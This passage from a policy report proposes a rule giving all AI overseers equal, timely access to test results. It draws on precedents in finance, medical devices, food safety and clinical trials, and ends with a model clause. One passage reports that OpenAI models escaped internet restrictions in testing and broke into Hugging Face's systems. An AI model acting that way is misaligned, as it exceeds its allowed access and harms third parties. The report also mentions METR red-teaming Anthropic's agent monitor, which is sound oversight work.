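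A bank has little reason to fear an unsolicited rating if it has never seen a rival agency contradict the one it hired. That fear could have made the rule work even if no agency had issued an unsolicited rating.

#### Equal data did not end shopping

In May 2013, Fitch's global head of structured finance, Kevin Duignan, said that "rating agency information arbitrage has been eliminated", according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* (2013). He meant that all the agencies now got the same information and knew that they did.

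The SEC still saw a problem with agencies competing for clients. In 2014, it banned agencies from issuing a rating if sales or marketing considerations had influenced the people responsible for it. In January 2015, the SEC found that in 2011, after the equal-access rule took effect, S&P had loosened its criteria for some commercial mortgage securities to win business.

Duignan and the SEC could both be right, because Rule 17g-5 equalises what agencies know but still lets the bank decide which of them to hire and pay. The *2017 Annual Report on NRSROs* shows how much that choice can vary. In the first half of 2017, Moody's rated every American deal that pooled commercial mortgages from many borrowers, but only 29% by value of deals with a single borrower. S&P's shares were 17% and 73% respectively. Issuers were clearly not treating the agencies as interchangeable, but these figures don't show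 that they were looking for leniency, since agencies can specialise.

#### What the rule costs and where it stops

In 2024, SEC staff estimated that the rule takes the industry about 61,900 hours and $14.1 million a year. Monthly updates for existing deals take about 90% of those hours. For a new deal, posting the data costs about $870, because the bank has already prepared it for the agency it hired. For AI developers, keeping every overseer up to date may therefore cost much more than giving them all the same initial files.

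The rule does not cover securities that foreign issuers sell only outside the United States. The SEC exempted them because foreign regulators and firms objected that the rule could disrupt their markets and conflict with local law, and it made the exemption permanent in 2019. An international rule for AI overseers would probably meet similar objections, especially about confidentiality.

### Fair disclosure to investors

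Another SEC rule, Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), protects everyone who might trade a company's shares. The SEC adopted it in August 2000, after reports that companies were telling favoured analysts and fund managers about their profits before telling the public. Those who heard first could make money at everyone else's expense. The SEC also worried that analysts would write kindly about a company to keep their access, much as a voluntary tester of AI models might.

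If a company deliberately tells a market professional something important, it must tell the public at the same time. If an executive discloses something important by accident, the company must publish it promptly, usually within 24 hours of a senior official learning of the mistake. The main exception is for disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential.

Researchers have found signs that the regulation reduced private briefing. Gintschel and Markov (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD*, measured how much share prices moved when analysts published forecasts and recommendations. The movements were 28% smaller after the regulation took effect, as one would expect if analysts had lost some of their inside information. But the technology share bubble was bursting at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the regulation caused the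 whole drop.

Private meetings still gave some investors an advantage after the regulation. In *What Are We Meeting For?*, Solomon and Soltes (2015) studied one large company's records of its private meetings with investors and found that investors who met managers made better-informed trades. The managers may not have broken the regulation, because they could have given details that seemed unimportant on their own but were useful to an expert who combined them with other information.

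Private conversations are also hard to police. In 2022, AT&T agreed to pay $6.25 million to settle an SEC case about phone calls its staff made to analysts at about 20 firms in 2016. The SEC alleged that AT&T expected disappointing revenue and used the calls to get the analysts to lower their forecasts. A rule that covered only written reports would not have applied to these calls.

Regulation Fair Disclosure seems to have harmed smaller companies. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, found that small firms lost analysts and had to pay more to raise money. The effect was stronger for companies with complicated information to explain, and public announcements did not make up for the lost private conversations. AI test results also often need long technical discussions, and developers might hold fewer discussions if they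 had to repeat each one with every overseer.

Regulation FD stopped companies from briefing share analysts in private but exempted rating agencies. Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005), in *Informational Effects of Regulation FD*, found that share prices then reacted more strongly to changes in credit ratings, apparently because investors realised that the agencies now knew things that other analysts did not. A parity rule that exempts one overseer could likewise make its verdict more influential, and that overseer would then be more attractive to a developer that wants to sway the rest.

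Congress removed the agencies' exemption in 2010, although companies can still brief an agency that agrees to confidentiality.

### Declaring earlier applications

Equal access to data doesn't help an overseer that doesn't know about an earlier refusal. European medical device law, which lets manufacturers choose their notified body, deals with refusals directly.

Suppose half of all devices are good, and a notified body approves 90% of good devices and 20% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 devices, the first body approves 450 good ones and 100 bad ones. The manufacturers of the 450 rejected devices, of which only 50 are good, try a second body. It approves 45 good devices and 80 bad ones.

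If the second body doesn't know about the refusals, it will believe that a device it approves has a 450/550, or 82%, chance of being good. The true figure is 45/125, or 36%. Declaring the earlier refusal would correct this mistake without any new tests.

#### The Medical Device Regulation

Article 53 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. The EU was overhauling its device law after the scandal over PIP breast implants, which a French company had filled with industrial silicone. The article has three main requirements:

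- A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at the same time for the same assessment.
- When it applies, it must declare whether it withdrew an earlier application before another body reached a decision, and give information about any earlier refusal.
- A notified body must tell the others, through a shared database, when a manufacturer withdraws before a decision.

The rules on withdrawals close a loophole. A manufacturer can often tell from a notified body's questions that a refusal is likely. If it had to declare only refusals, it could withdraw in time and apply elsewhere without disclosing the first attempt. Because the notified body must also report the withdrawal, the manufacturer can't conceal it just by leaving it out of the next application.

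It is too early to tell how well this works. The EU's database was years late, and notified bodies did not have to use its certificate section until May 2026. The regulation has also made it hard for manufacturers to find a notified body with free capacity, which would limit shopping even without Article 53. Even if shopping has declined since 2021, it would be hard to tell how much Article 53 contributed.

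The ban on simultaneous applications suits medical devices but could do harm if lawmakers copied it for AI overseers. It stops a manufacturer from applying everywhere at once and keeping the best answer, but it also forces the manufacturer to apply to one body at a time and lets it choose which comes first. This matters little when one approval is enough, as long as later bodies hear about refusals. But in Khantadze and colleagues' model, a developer that wants approval from several overseers can exploit a forced sequence.

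#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adopts part of this design for some high-risk AI systems. Under Annex VII, a provider that applies to a notified body must include a written declaration that the same application "has not been lodged with any other notified body". This requirement covers applications to assess the provider's quality management and applications to assess a system's technical documents.

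This is weaker than Article 53 because the annex does not explicitly require providers to disclose earlier refusals or withdrawals. One could read "has not been lodged" as covering applications that have already ended, but a provider could change its system slightly and argue that the new application is not the same one.

Article 45 of the Act partly makes up for this by requiring notified bodies to tell each other which approvals and certificates they have refused.

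| | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous applications | Banned | Banned in effect by the declaration |
| Applicant must describe earlier refusals | Yes | Not expressly |
| Applicant must declare earlier withdrawals | Yes | Not expressly |
| Notified bodies tell each other about refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Notified bodies tell each other about withdrawn applications | Yes | No |

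The Act in the last row leaves open a loophole that the device rules close. A provider that expects a refusal can withdraw its application and apply to another notified body, and the Act doesn't require anyone to tell that body about the withdrawal.

The procedure also covers few systems. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, the provider assesses its own system. Annex VII applies mainly to biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces, and only in some cases. It doesn't apply to general-purpose models like Mythos or Astra.

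### Registering studies before they begin

A firm can comply with every rule described so far and still show a bad result to nobody. Regulators can reduce this risk by recording that a study exists before anyone knows its result.

#### Food safety in the EU

Regulation 2019/1381 covers products that the EU's food safety agency assesses, including pesticides, food additives and genetically modified crops. The European Commission proposed it after a fitness check of EU food law and a citizens' petition against glyphosate that gathered more than a million signatures. The petitioners objected, among other things, to regulators relying on unpublished industry studies.

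Since March 2021, a company that commissions a study to support an EU application has had to notify the agency of the study's title, scope, laboratory and planned dates. The laboratory must notify the agency too, so the agency can compare the company's list with one that the company doesn't control.

The penalty is delay. If an application relies on a study that the company didn't tell the agency about in advance, and the company has no good reason for this, the application is invalid. The company can notify the agency of the study and reapply, but the agency then waits six months before it starts checking the new application. The same wait applies if a company notified the agency of a study and then left it out of the application without a good reason. For a company with a valuable product, six months of lost sales could easily exceed a modest fine. The agency also doesn't have to prove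 that anyone meant to deceive it.

The rule might not have caught the pesticide studies that Mie and Rudén found. The duty to notify covers studies that a company carries out to support an EU application. Companies did at least some of the missing studies for American regulators, and could argue that the duty didn't cover them. A separate law still requires companies to submit relevant safety studies, but it was already in force when many of the studies were left out. The rule is also weaker for foreign laboratories, which the EU can reach only through agreements with other countries.

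No published evaluation has yet shown whether companies now withhold fewer studies. An evaluation would need an independent list of studies to compare with the agency's, like the one Mie and Rudén used.

#### Clinical trials

Registration has a longer history in medicine. In June 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for hiding unfavourable trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in children. The company had run at least five such trials and published one. That September, the editors of leading medical journals announced their registration requirement. A 2007 American law requires many drug and device trials to be registered no later than 21 days after the first patient joins. For most of these trials, it also requires results to be reported within a year of finishing.

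*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) showed the value of a list of trials by comparing what the FDA and doctors could see for 12 antidepressants. Drug companies had long had to tell the FDA about trials they planned to use in an application, but doctors had no such list and relied on journals.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if favourable | Not published |
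|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 38 | 37 | Does not apply | 1 |
| Unfavourable or unclear | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have found 48 of them (94%) favourable. The FDA knew that only 38 of 74 trials (51%) were. The companies had given doctors and the FDA different evidence, and only the FDA could tell, because it had a list of the trials.

Public registration appears to have changed what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied 55 large American trials of treatments to prevent or treat heart disease. Registration was becoming a requirement around 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers who name their main measure in advance can't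 easily switch to whichever one looks best. Treatments may also have become harder to improve on, so registration probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

Registration works badly if nobody compares the entry with the report. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) found that in 31% of 147 properly registered trials, the main measure in the published article differed from the registered one. The journals could have caught this by checking the public registry.

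Organisers also often miss the legal deadline for results. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had done so on time, and 64% had reported by the time of the study. They could calculate these figures only because the trials were on a register. Late results are a smaller problem than results nobody knows about, because an overseer can ask for a registered trial's results by name.

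The medical rules require registration of trials on patients but not of most early laboratory work. The equivalent for AI would be to register the tests that a developer plans to use in its safety case. Registering every test would be impractical, because a developer can run thousands in a day.

### The declaration that the FDA dropped

Before researchers can test a drug on people in the United States, an ethics board has to approve the plan. Some boards belong to hospitals or universities, and others are private companies that charge a fee. A researcher or drug company unhappy with one board can often go to another.

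In 1998, the health department's inspector general reported hearing of a few cases in which researchers had switched review boards without the new board knowing about the first. The inspector general recommended requiring researchers to disclose earlier reviews. In March 2002, the FDA asked for comments on a rule that would have required this. It asked, among other things, how common the problem was and whether researchers should disclose every earlier review or only unfavourable ones.

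The FDA withdrew the proposal in January 2006 after concluding from the comments that shopping for ethics boards either did not happen or was not a big enough problem to justify a rule.

The comments were weak evidence that shopping was rare, because a board can't report a hidden refusal it never learned of, and researchers who had hidden one were unlikely to write to the FDA about it. But the inspector general had only a few anecdotes, and researchers have innocent reasons to change boards, such as a slow review or a new hospital joining the trial. The FDA therefore had no good estimate of how common shopping was.

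It could have collected one, for example by requiring declarations for a trial period, or by asking boards for lists of the studies they had refused and checking whether other boards later approved them.

Three years after the withdrawal, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that it had sent three private boards a plan to test a fictitious surgical gel on patients (*Undercover Tests Show the Institutional Review Board System Is Vulnerable to Unethical Manipulation*, 2009). Two boards rejected the plan as too risky, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it. Like the journalists' fake hip, this showed that shopping could succeed, but not how often anyone did it. It also strengthened the case for a declaration, because a board that knew about two refusals would surely have looked harder at the gel.

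### Which behaviour each rule stops

None of these rules addresses every way a firm can play one overseer off against another. The equal-access rules control when information arrives, but they don't stop one overseer from deciding before the others are ready. The declarations reveal earlier refusals but not the evidence behind a favourable decision. Only registration reveals tests whose results nobody outside the firm has seen.

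| Rule | Hiding results | Hiding refusals | Hiding tests | Choosing the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 17g-5 | Stops it for data given to a hired agency | No | No | Partly: data arrive together, but ratings need not |
| Regulation FD | Stops it for important information, unless the recipient agrees to confidentiality | No | No | Partly: investors hear at the same time |
| Medical Device Regulation, Article 53 | No | Yes, including withdrawals before a decision | No | No: applications must go one at a time |
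| AI Act, Annex VII with Article 45 | No | Partly: withdrawals can stay hidden | No | No: applications must go one at a time |
| Regulation 2019/1381 | Partly: companies must include notified studies or justify leaving them out | No | Yes, for studies supporting an EU application | No |
| Clinical trial registration | Partly: many results arrive late or never | No | Yes, for the trials it covers | No |
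| FDA proposal, withdrawn | No | Would have revealed earlier reviews | No | No |

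## Draft a disclosure-parity rule for AI overseers

A rule for AI overseers can borrow a lot from the rules in finance, medicine and food safety, but it also needs to control when overseers give their verdicts, which those rules mostly don't do.

### Equal information is not enough

The earlier example had 1,200 models, half of them safe. The lenient overseer had an approval threshold of 0.6, and the strict one had a threshold of 0.8.

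| Rule | Lenient overseer approves | Strict overseer approves | Approvals per model | Unsafe models the lenient overseer approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the developer messages each in private | 5/6 | 5/8 | 1.458 | 400 |
| Same verdict date, different results | 5/6 | 5/8 | 1.458 | 400 |
| Content parity, final verdicts in turn | 5/6 | 5/8 | 1.458 | 400 |
| Content parity, same verdict date, final verdicts | 5/8 | 5/8 | 1.25 | 150 |
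| Content parity, verdicts in turn, reopening duty | 5/8 in the end | 5/8 | 1.25 | 150 in the end |

Without a rule, the developer shows four tests to the lenient overseer and nine to the strict one. Requiring both to decide on the same day changes nothing, because each still sees only the tests it was shown.

Content parity alone changes nothing either if an overseer's early verdict stands. The developer publishes four results, collects the lenient overseer's verdict and then publishes the other five. Both overseers end up with identical files, but by then the lenient one has approved 250 models that the files show to be unsafe.

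Timing parity also has a gap if it covers only the results that exist so far. The developer can send four results to both overseers on Monday, get the lenient overseer's verdict on Friday, and send the other five results to both the following Monday. This complies with the rule, because both overseers received every result at the same time and neither gave a verdict before the other had the same file. The rule therefore has to state which results the overseers must have before either can approve.

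A common verdict date can also fail. Suppose both overseers judge after four tests, and the lenient one approves 1,000 models while the strict one refuses them all. The developer then runs the other five tests and reapplies to the strict overseer, which approves 750. The outcome is the same as if the overseers had given their verdicts in turn. Khantadze and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each overseer acts only once, but a real overseer that refuses a model will often let the developer reapply. A reopening duty prevents this outcome by requiring the lenient overseer to reconsider its approvals in light of the five new results.

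The duty needs a deadline. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's newest Mythos model for just under ten weeks. Suppose a model is on sale for ten weeks, an approval is worth the same each week, and the last five results come out just after the lenient overseer approves. If that overseer takes two weeks to reopen its verdict, the developer keeps a fifth of its gain from choosing the order of the results. If it takes five weeks, the developer keeps half. If the developer has already released the model's weights for download, reopening comes too late, and only a complete set of results before the first approval will help.

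### Which overseers the rule covers

If the rule leaves out a lenient overseer, the developer can still ask it for a verdict after four tests. The list of covered bodies is getting longer. Besides state institutes, Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

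It seems reasonable for the rule to cover any body whose verdict someone relies on, for example when a developer cites it in public or another overseer uses it. A rule limited to state institutes would be too narrow, because a developer could get quick approval from a private evaluator and show it to the institutes.

Some bodies on such a list can keep secrets better than others. Those that accept strict security conditions could get the full results, and the rest could get a list of the tests and their dates. Even the list of tests would help the lenient overseer in the example. If it saw that the developer had planned nine tests and reported four, it would know to wait.

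### What counts as the same model

A narrow definition of "same model" would make the rule easy to avoid. The developer could give the lenient overseer four results on one version and the strict overseer nine results on the next. If both versions have the same faults, the developer again gets 1.458 approvals per model, without ever showing two overseers different results on the "same" model.

Model versions can also matter long before release. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recount in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI's models got around internet restrictions during internal testing in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A disclosure rule that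 applies only from release would therefore miss some of the most important results.

The rule should treat all setups of a model, whatever their safeguards and tools, and all versions that the developer trained from it as one model. A result for Fable may not hold for Mythos, and a result for a model with internet access may not hold for one without it. An overseer can judge whether a result holds for both only if it has both results. Every result should carry a label with the version, safeguards and tools.

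A broad definition could require too many disclosures, since most of a company's products may descend from a few old models. The drafter could limit the duty to versions that the developer has used or offered in the past year, including those used only internally. The one-year limit is a guess, but it would have covered all four versions of Mythos.

### Results, access or both

A duty to share results is less burdensome than a duty to give access, but if it covers only what the developer hands over, it misses what overseers find on their own. Suppose the strict overseer has access to the models and tests for all twelve faults. It approves only the 600 safe models. If the lenient overseer decides using the developer's four tests, it still approves 1,000 models, for a total of zero by its own weighting. If it waits for the strict overseer's findings, it approves the same 600 models, for a total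 of 600. Even with the developer's nine tests, its total was only 375. The rule should therefore also require overseers to share their own results with each other.

Equal access is harder to arrange. The six METR employees at Anthropic have company equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A developer can't give every overseer a desk, and Charnock and colleagues warn that each visit takes up staff time and exposes trade secrets.

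The rule could instead require equal terms. If one overseer gets access under certain security conditions, any other overseer that meets them could ask for the same access, and the developer would have to give reasons for refusing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer explain such refusals to the evaluator concerned. For parity, the other overseers should get the explanation too, so they know whose verdict rests on less evidence.

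### How long delivery may take

A gap between the first and last delivery does little harm if nobody approves the model during it. American testers could still have the 30 days before release that the June executive order asks for, and even start earlier than everyone else, as long as they withheld approval until the others had the results. The White House might accept this more readily than a rule requiring simultaneous delivery. Its stated aim in September was to secure American systems first, which requires early access but can be done before any approval.

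So the rule needs two time limits. The first is for passing on a result, and two working days should be enough for a file that already exists. The second gives overseers time to read the results before any of them may approve, and ten working days may be a workable start. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve later models, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Overseers could do much of their reading in those two weeks if the developer sent its first results at the start.

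Refusals and warnings shouldn't have to wait. An overseer that finds a dangerous fault should be able to report it the same day. An early refusal could sway the other overseers unduly, but they would soon have the results it was based on and could reach their own view.

### Whether to register tests in advance

The developer should file a list of planned tests, including the number of runs, with every overseer before testing starts, so that each overseer knows which results to expect and can wait for all of them. The list also shows whether a reported pass was the best of several runs.

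In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or starts using one internally. That requirement would create a natural date for filing the test list, which could go to overseers with the plan for the assessment.

Registration alone doesn't stop the developer from choosing the order in which overseers reach their verdicts. It can register four tests, collect an approval and then register five more. Every addition to the list must therefore trigger the reopening duty, so that all overseers look again. The list should cover only the tests that a developer intends to use in its safety case or runs for an overseer, since registering every quick experiment would make the important ones hard to find.

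### Declaring refusals and unfinished reviews

If all overseers share all results, one overseer's refusal adds no new data, but it shows the others how that overseer read the data, which can matter as much. European authorities had a brain-development study of the pesticide ethoprophos for years before they learned that American reviewers had found harm in it.

Unfinished reviews could cause more confusion than refusals. In June 2026, a frontier developer published a blueprint for federal law that would require testing by CAISI before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. A foreign overseer might then see the model on sale and assume that CAISI had found nothing wrong.

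Suppose that half of all models are safe, that 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones pass CAISI's test, and that CAISI finishes half of its reviews in time. A model that has passed is 75% likely to be safe. If CAISI has reported no failure, either because the model passed or because the review wasn't finished, the model is only 59% likely to be safe. An overseer that requires at least a 70% chance of safety should approve the first model and refuse the second, so it needs to know whether a model has actually passed.

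AI developers should also declare when an overseer asked for access and didn't get it, which drug and device companies rarely need to do. Britain's institute didn't receive Mythos 5.1 before release, so it never refused the model. A declaration limited to overseers' refusals would have omitted this lack of access.

### Who may grant exceptions

Some results, such as a working method for making a pathogen more lethal, will be too dangerous to send to every overseer. If the developer decides which results these are, it can withhold whatever it likes. An overseer that benefits from knowing more than the others isn't a good judge either. A small panel drawn from several overseers could decide most cases, but governments will almost certainly insist on deciding about their own classified material.

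Exceptions need limits, no matter who grants them. Suppose the panel lets the developer withhold the last five results from the lenient overseer. If that overseer must still give its verdict, it will approve 1,000 models, just as it would without any rule. An overseer denied a result should therefore have the right to delay its verdict. It should also learn that the result exists, what it is about and whether it would be likely to change the verdict. METR already says whether redactions affected its conclusions, and Charnock and colleagues recommend that all evaluators working inside companies do the same.

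### When the rule makes little difference

Parity doesn't help if the developer needs only one approval, because the developer can stop once the lenient overseer approves, which happens with probability 5/6 under every rule in the table. Declaring refusals or taking the choice of overseer away from the developer might help.

The same can happen when both approvals are useful to the developer but one matters much more. If the strict overseer's approval is worth less than a third as much to the developer as the lenient one's, the developer will give up on the strict overseer under joint verdicts. It then runs only four tests, and the lenient overseer approves 1,000 models as before. The developer loses the strict overseer's approvals under parity, but the lenient overseer is no better off. This could well happen if the lenient overseer is in a large market and the strict one is in a small country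 or has no legal power.

At the other extreme, the developer may need approval from every overseer. The developer then gains nothing from the order of verdicts as long as the overseers look ahead, so a rule on timing is unnecessary. Content parity may still be useful, since it can stop a busy overseer from relying on another's investigation when it could check the evidence itself.

The rule therefore matters most between these cases, when several approvals each have some value but none is decisive. Frontier developers are roughly in that position now. No single overseer decides whether a model is released worldwide, but several can affect its sales, reputation or access to a market.

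### Whether current proposals would equalise access

Most recent proposals would give outsiders much better information about AI companies, but they barely address whether all outsiders would get the same information.

#### Evaluators inside companies

Charnock and colleagues use "access parity" to mean that evaluators should have the same continuous access as company employees who assess risks. This would narrow the gap between the developer and an evaluator with that access, but could widen the gap between that evaluator and other overseers.

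They do recommend detailed public reports at least once a quarter, which every other overseer could read at the same time. These reports would bring overseers closer to parity, but they would leave out sensitive evidence. A quarter is also longer than the ten weeks for which Mythos 5.1 was current, so a model could be released and replaced between two reports. Serious problems that the company fails to fix would be reported to "an appropriate government body", so other governments might have to wait to learn about them.

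In the first trials, even a single evaluator had uneven access. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they couldn't question the model involved. METR's findings on the two companies therefore rest on different kinds of evidence.

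Several evaluators now work with the same developer. OpenAI, for example, signed agreements with four on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Yet according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there are no standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. Whether METR can read what Accenture finds therefore depends on each contract.

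Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on them. This could make parity easier to check. If every overseer had the same numbered list of claims, they could quickly compare the evidence each had received for each claim.

A developer that gives access voluntarily can also take it back. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Under a parity rule, other overseers would still have copies of the results if METR lost its access, though the rule wouldn't give METR authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

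#### The White House accord and Anthropic's framework

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord six companies signed with the White House in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and a company can keep its pledge on outside scrutiny by working with either auditors or evaluators, without giving other overseers any test results.

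Anthropic's June policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, has a similar limit. It would let a developer meet its obligations with a single qualified outside evaluator, which would publish its assessment of the company's tests and risk reports. Publication would help other overseers, but a developer that needs only one evaluator and can choose which one has a clear opportunity for forum shopping.

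#### Amodei's November plan

Amodei's November essay goes further, with compulsory testing, evaluators inside every frontier company and a government power to block dangerous releases. Two uses of "and/or" in it matter for parity. Stanton quotes Amodei as writing that companies should share key sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators". A law with that wording would let a developer inform one and leave out the other. Amodei would also have government agencies "and/or" outside organisations they license do the testing. If a developer could pick its licensed tester, it could look for a lenient one, as device makers can in Europe.

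The power to block a release would make one American decision much more important than any private verdict, but it wouldn't replace the other overseers. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Developers would then still answer to state and foreign bodies, each with its own rules on what developers must show it. Changing "and/or" to "and" would be an easy improvement, and adding a sentence on when each body must receive the information would be better still.

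#### The Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency next year. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for it: humans should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, governments and the public should hear about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should do good rather than harm.

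This is the most promising place for a parity rule, because it involves many governments and already includes a duty to inform them. But telling Washington in March and London in May would satisfy that duty. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could specify whether all governments get the same results and when.

Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Those countries will share evidence with AISI from the start if they test models together, but they may just follow its verdicts if AISI sends them only its conclusions.

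Neither the backers nor the critics of these plans have prominently demanded parity between overseers. Someone may have proposed it elsewhere, and most parts of the clause below have precedents in other industries.

### A model clause

Overseers could agree to this clause among themselves, and a legislature could make it binding on developers. The time limits are starting points.

1. *This rule covers every overseer on a published list. Any body whose verdict a developer cites, or another overseer uses, must be on the list.* Otherwise, the developer can take an early approval from a body outside the rule and use it to influence those inside.

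2. *"Model" includes all versions that a developer has trained from the same model and has used or offered in the past year, with any safeguards and tools. Each result must state which version and setup it concerns.* This stops a developer from splitting the evidence between two versions, and lets overseers decide for themselves whether a result carries over.

3. *A developer that gives one listed overseer a result must give it to all of them within two working days. Overseers must share the results of their own tests within the same time.* The second sentence covers faults that the developer didn't look for or doesn't know about.

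4. *An overseer that meets the security conditions for a form of access may ask for it on equal terms. A developer that refuses must give its reasons to all listed overseers.* Full equality of access would be impractical, but an overseer should know when another has seen more.

5. *Before running a test that it will use to show that a model is safe, or that it runs for an overseer, a developer must register the test and the planned number of runs with all listed overseers.* They can then tell which results are missing and whether a reported pass was one of many attempts.

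6. *No listed overseer may approve a model until all of them have had every registered result for ten working days. Any overseer may refuse a model or issue a warning at once.* In the example, this cuts the lenient overseer's approvals of unsafe models from 400 to 150. The clause makes overseers wait for results and not for each other's verdicts, so a slow overseer can't hold up the rest.

7. *When a new result arrives after an approval, each overseer that approved the model must confirm, change or withdraw its verdict within ten working days.* Without this part, the developer could register four tests, collect the lenient approval and run the other five afterwards.

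8. *A developer must tell all listed overseers about every refusal, withdrawn application, unfinished review and rejected request for access.* Silence about a review could otherwise pass for approval.

9. *Only a panel of listed overseers may allow a developer to withhold a result, except that a government may decide for its own classified material. Each exception must be in writing and expire after 30 days unless renewed. The overseers affected must learn that the result exists and may postpone their verdicts.* The developer then has no say over exceptions, and an overseer that can't see a result doesn't have to approve the model without it.

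## Anticipate the costs of parity, and enforce it

Even a developer that follows the model clause may respond by producing less evidence. It may also have reason to fear leaks, or face a government order that conflicts with the clause. A developer that would rather not follow the clause must expect to lose more from a breach than it gains.

### Joint verdicts can leave everyone with less evidence

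In the two-overseer example, a developer that faces joint verdicts can test for four faults, which satisfies only the lenient overseer, or for nine, which satisfies both. If it runs the five extra tests, it loses 250 approvals from the lenient overseer and gains 750 from the strict one.

Khantadze and colleagues' model allows approvals to differ in value. Let *a* be what a lenient approval is worth to the developer and *b* what a strict one is worth. Four tests bring 5/6 × *a* per model, and nine bring 5/8 × (*a* + *b*). The developer prefers four tests when

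5/6 × *a* > 5/8 × (*a* + *b*).

Multiplying both sides by 24 gives 20*a* > 15*a* + 15*b*, or *a* > 3*b*. So a developer that values the lenient overseer's approval more than three times as much as the strict overseer's designs its evidence for the lenient overseer alone. The strict overseer then never approves, and the lenient one still approves 400 unsafe models, a third of all cases.

If the overseers had given final verdicts in turn, the developer would still have run the other five tests, and everyone would have learned that 250 of the approved models were unsafe. With joint verdicts, the developer doesn't run those tests, so nobody finds out. A duty to reopen verdicts has the same drawback, because the developer knows it would lose those 250 approvals if it ran the five tests.

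With a lenient threshold *t*₁ and a strict threshold *t*₂, both above the prior, the developer gives up on the strict overseer when *a*/*b* is greater than *t*₁/(*t*₂ − *t*₁). The next table keeps the strict threshold at 0.8.

| Lenient threshold | Developer ignores the strict overseer if the lenient approval is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.2 times as much |
| 0.60 | 3 times as much |
| 0.70 | 7 times as much |
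| 0.75 | 15 times as much |

The problem is therefore worst when the overseers' thresholds are far apart.

The lenient overseer can fix this by refusing to consider a model until the developer has tested for nine faults. The developer then runs the nine tests, because it would otherwise get no approvals. The lenient overseer's total, by its own weighting, rises from zero to 375. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) reaches the related conclusion that when sellers choose how to certify their goods, raising the certification standard can give the market more information.

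As with a higher threshold, the overseer has to keep to its minimum even when accepting less looks better. Suppose the developer brings five tests instead of nine. Of the 950 models that pass, 63% are safe, so approving them all would give the overseer a total payoff of 75, compared with zero for refusing. Insisting on the minimum works only if the developer needs the overseer's approval.

### A duty to share can discourage testing

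A developer that must share bad results may prefer not to look for them. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found that a seller will avoid testing its product only if the law requires it to disclose the results.

A duty to disclose test results can discourage testing because it changes what an overseer infers from silence. Suppose the earlier test is free, and 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones pass it. The overseer initially thinks the model is 50% likely to be safe and requires at least 45% to approve it, so it would approve a model it knew was untested. Without a duty to disclose, the overseer treats silence as a failed test and refuses. The developer therefore runs the test and wins approval 60% of the time. With a duty that everyone obeys, silence can only mean that the developer didn't test. The overseer still thinks the model is 50% likely to be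 safe and approves it, so the developer has no reason to test.

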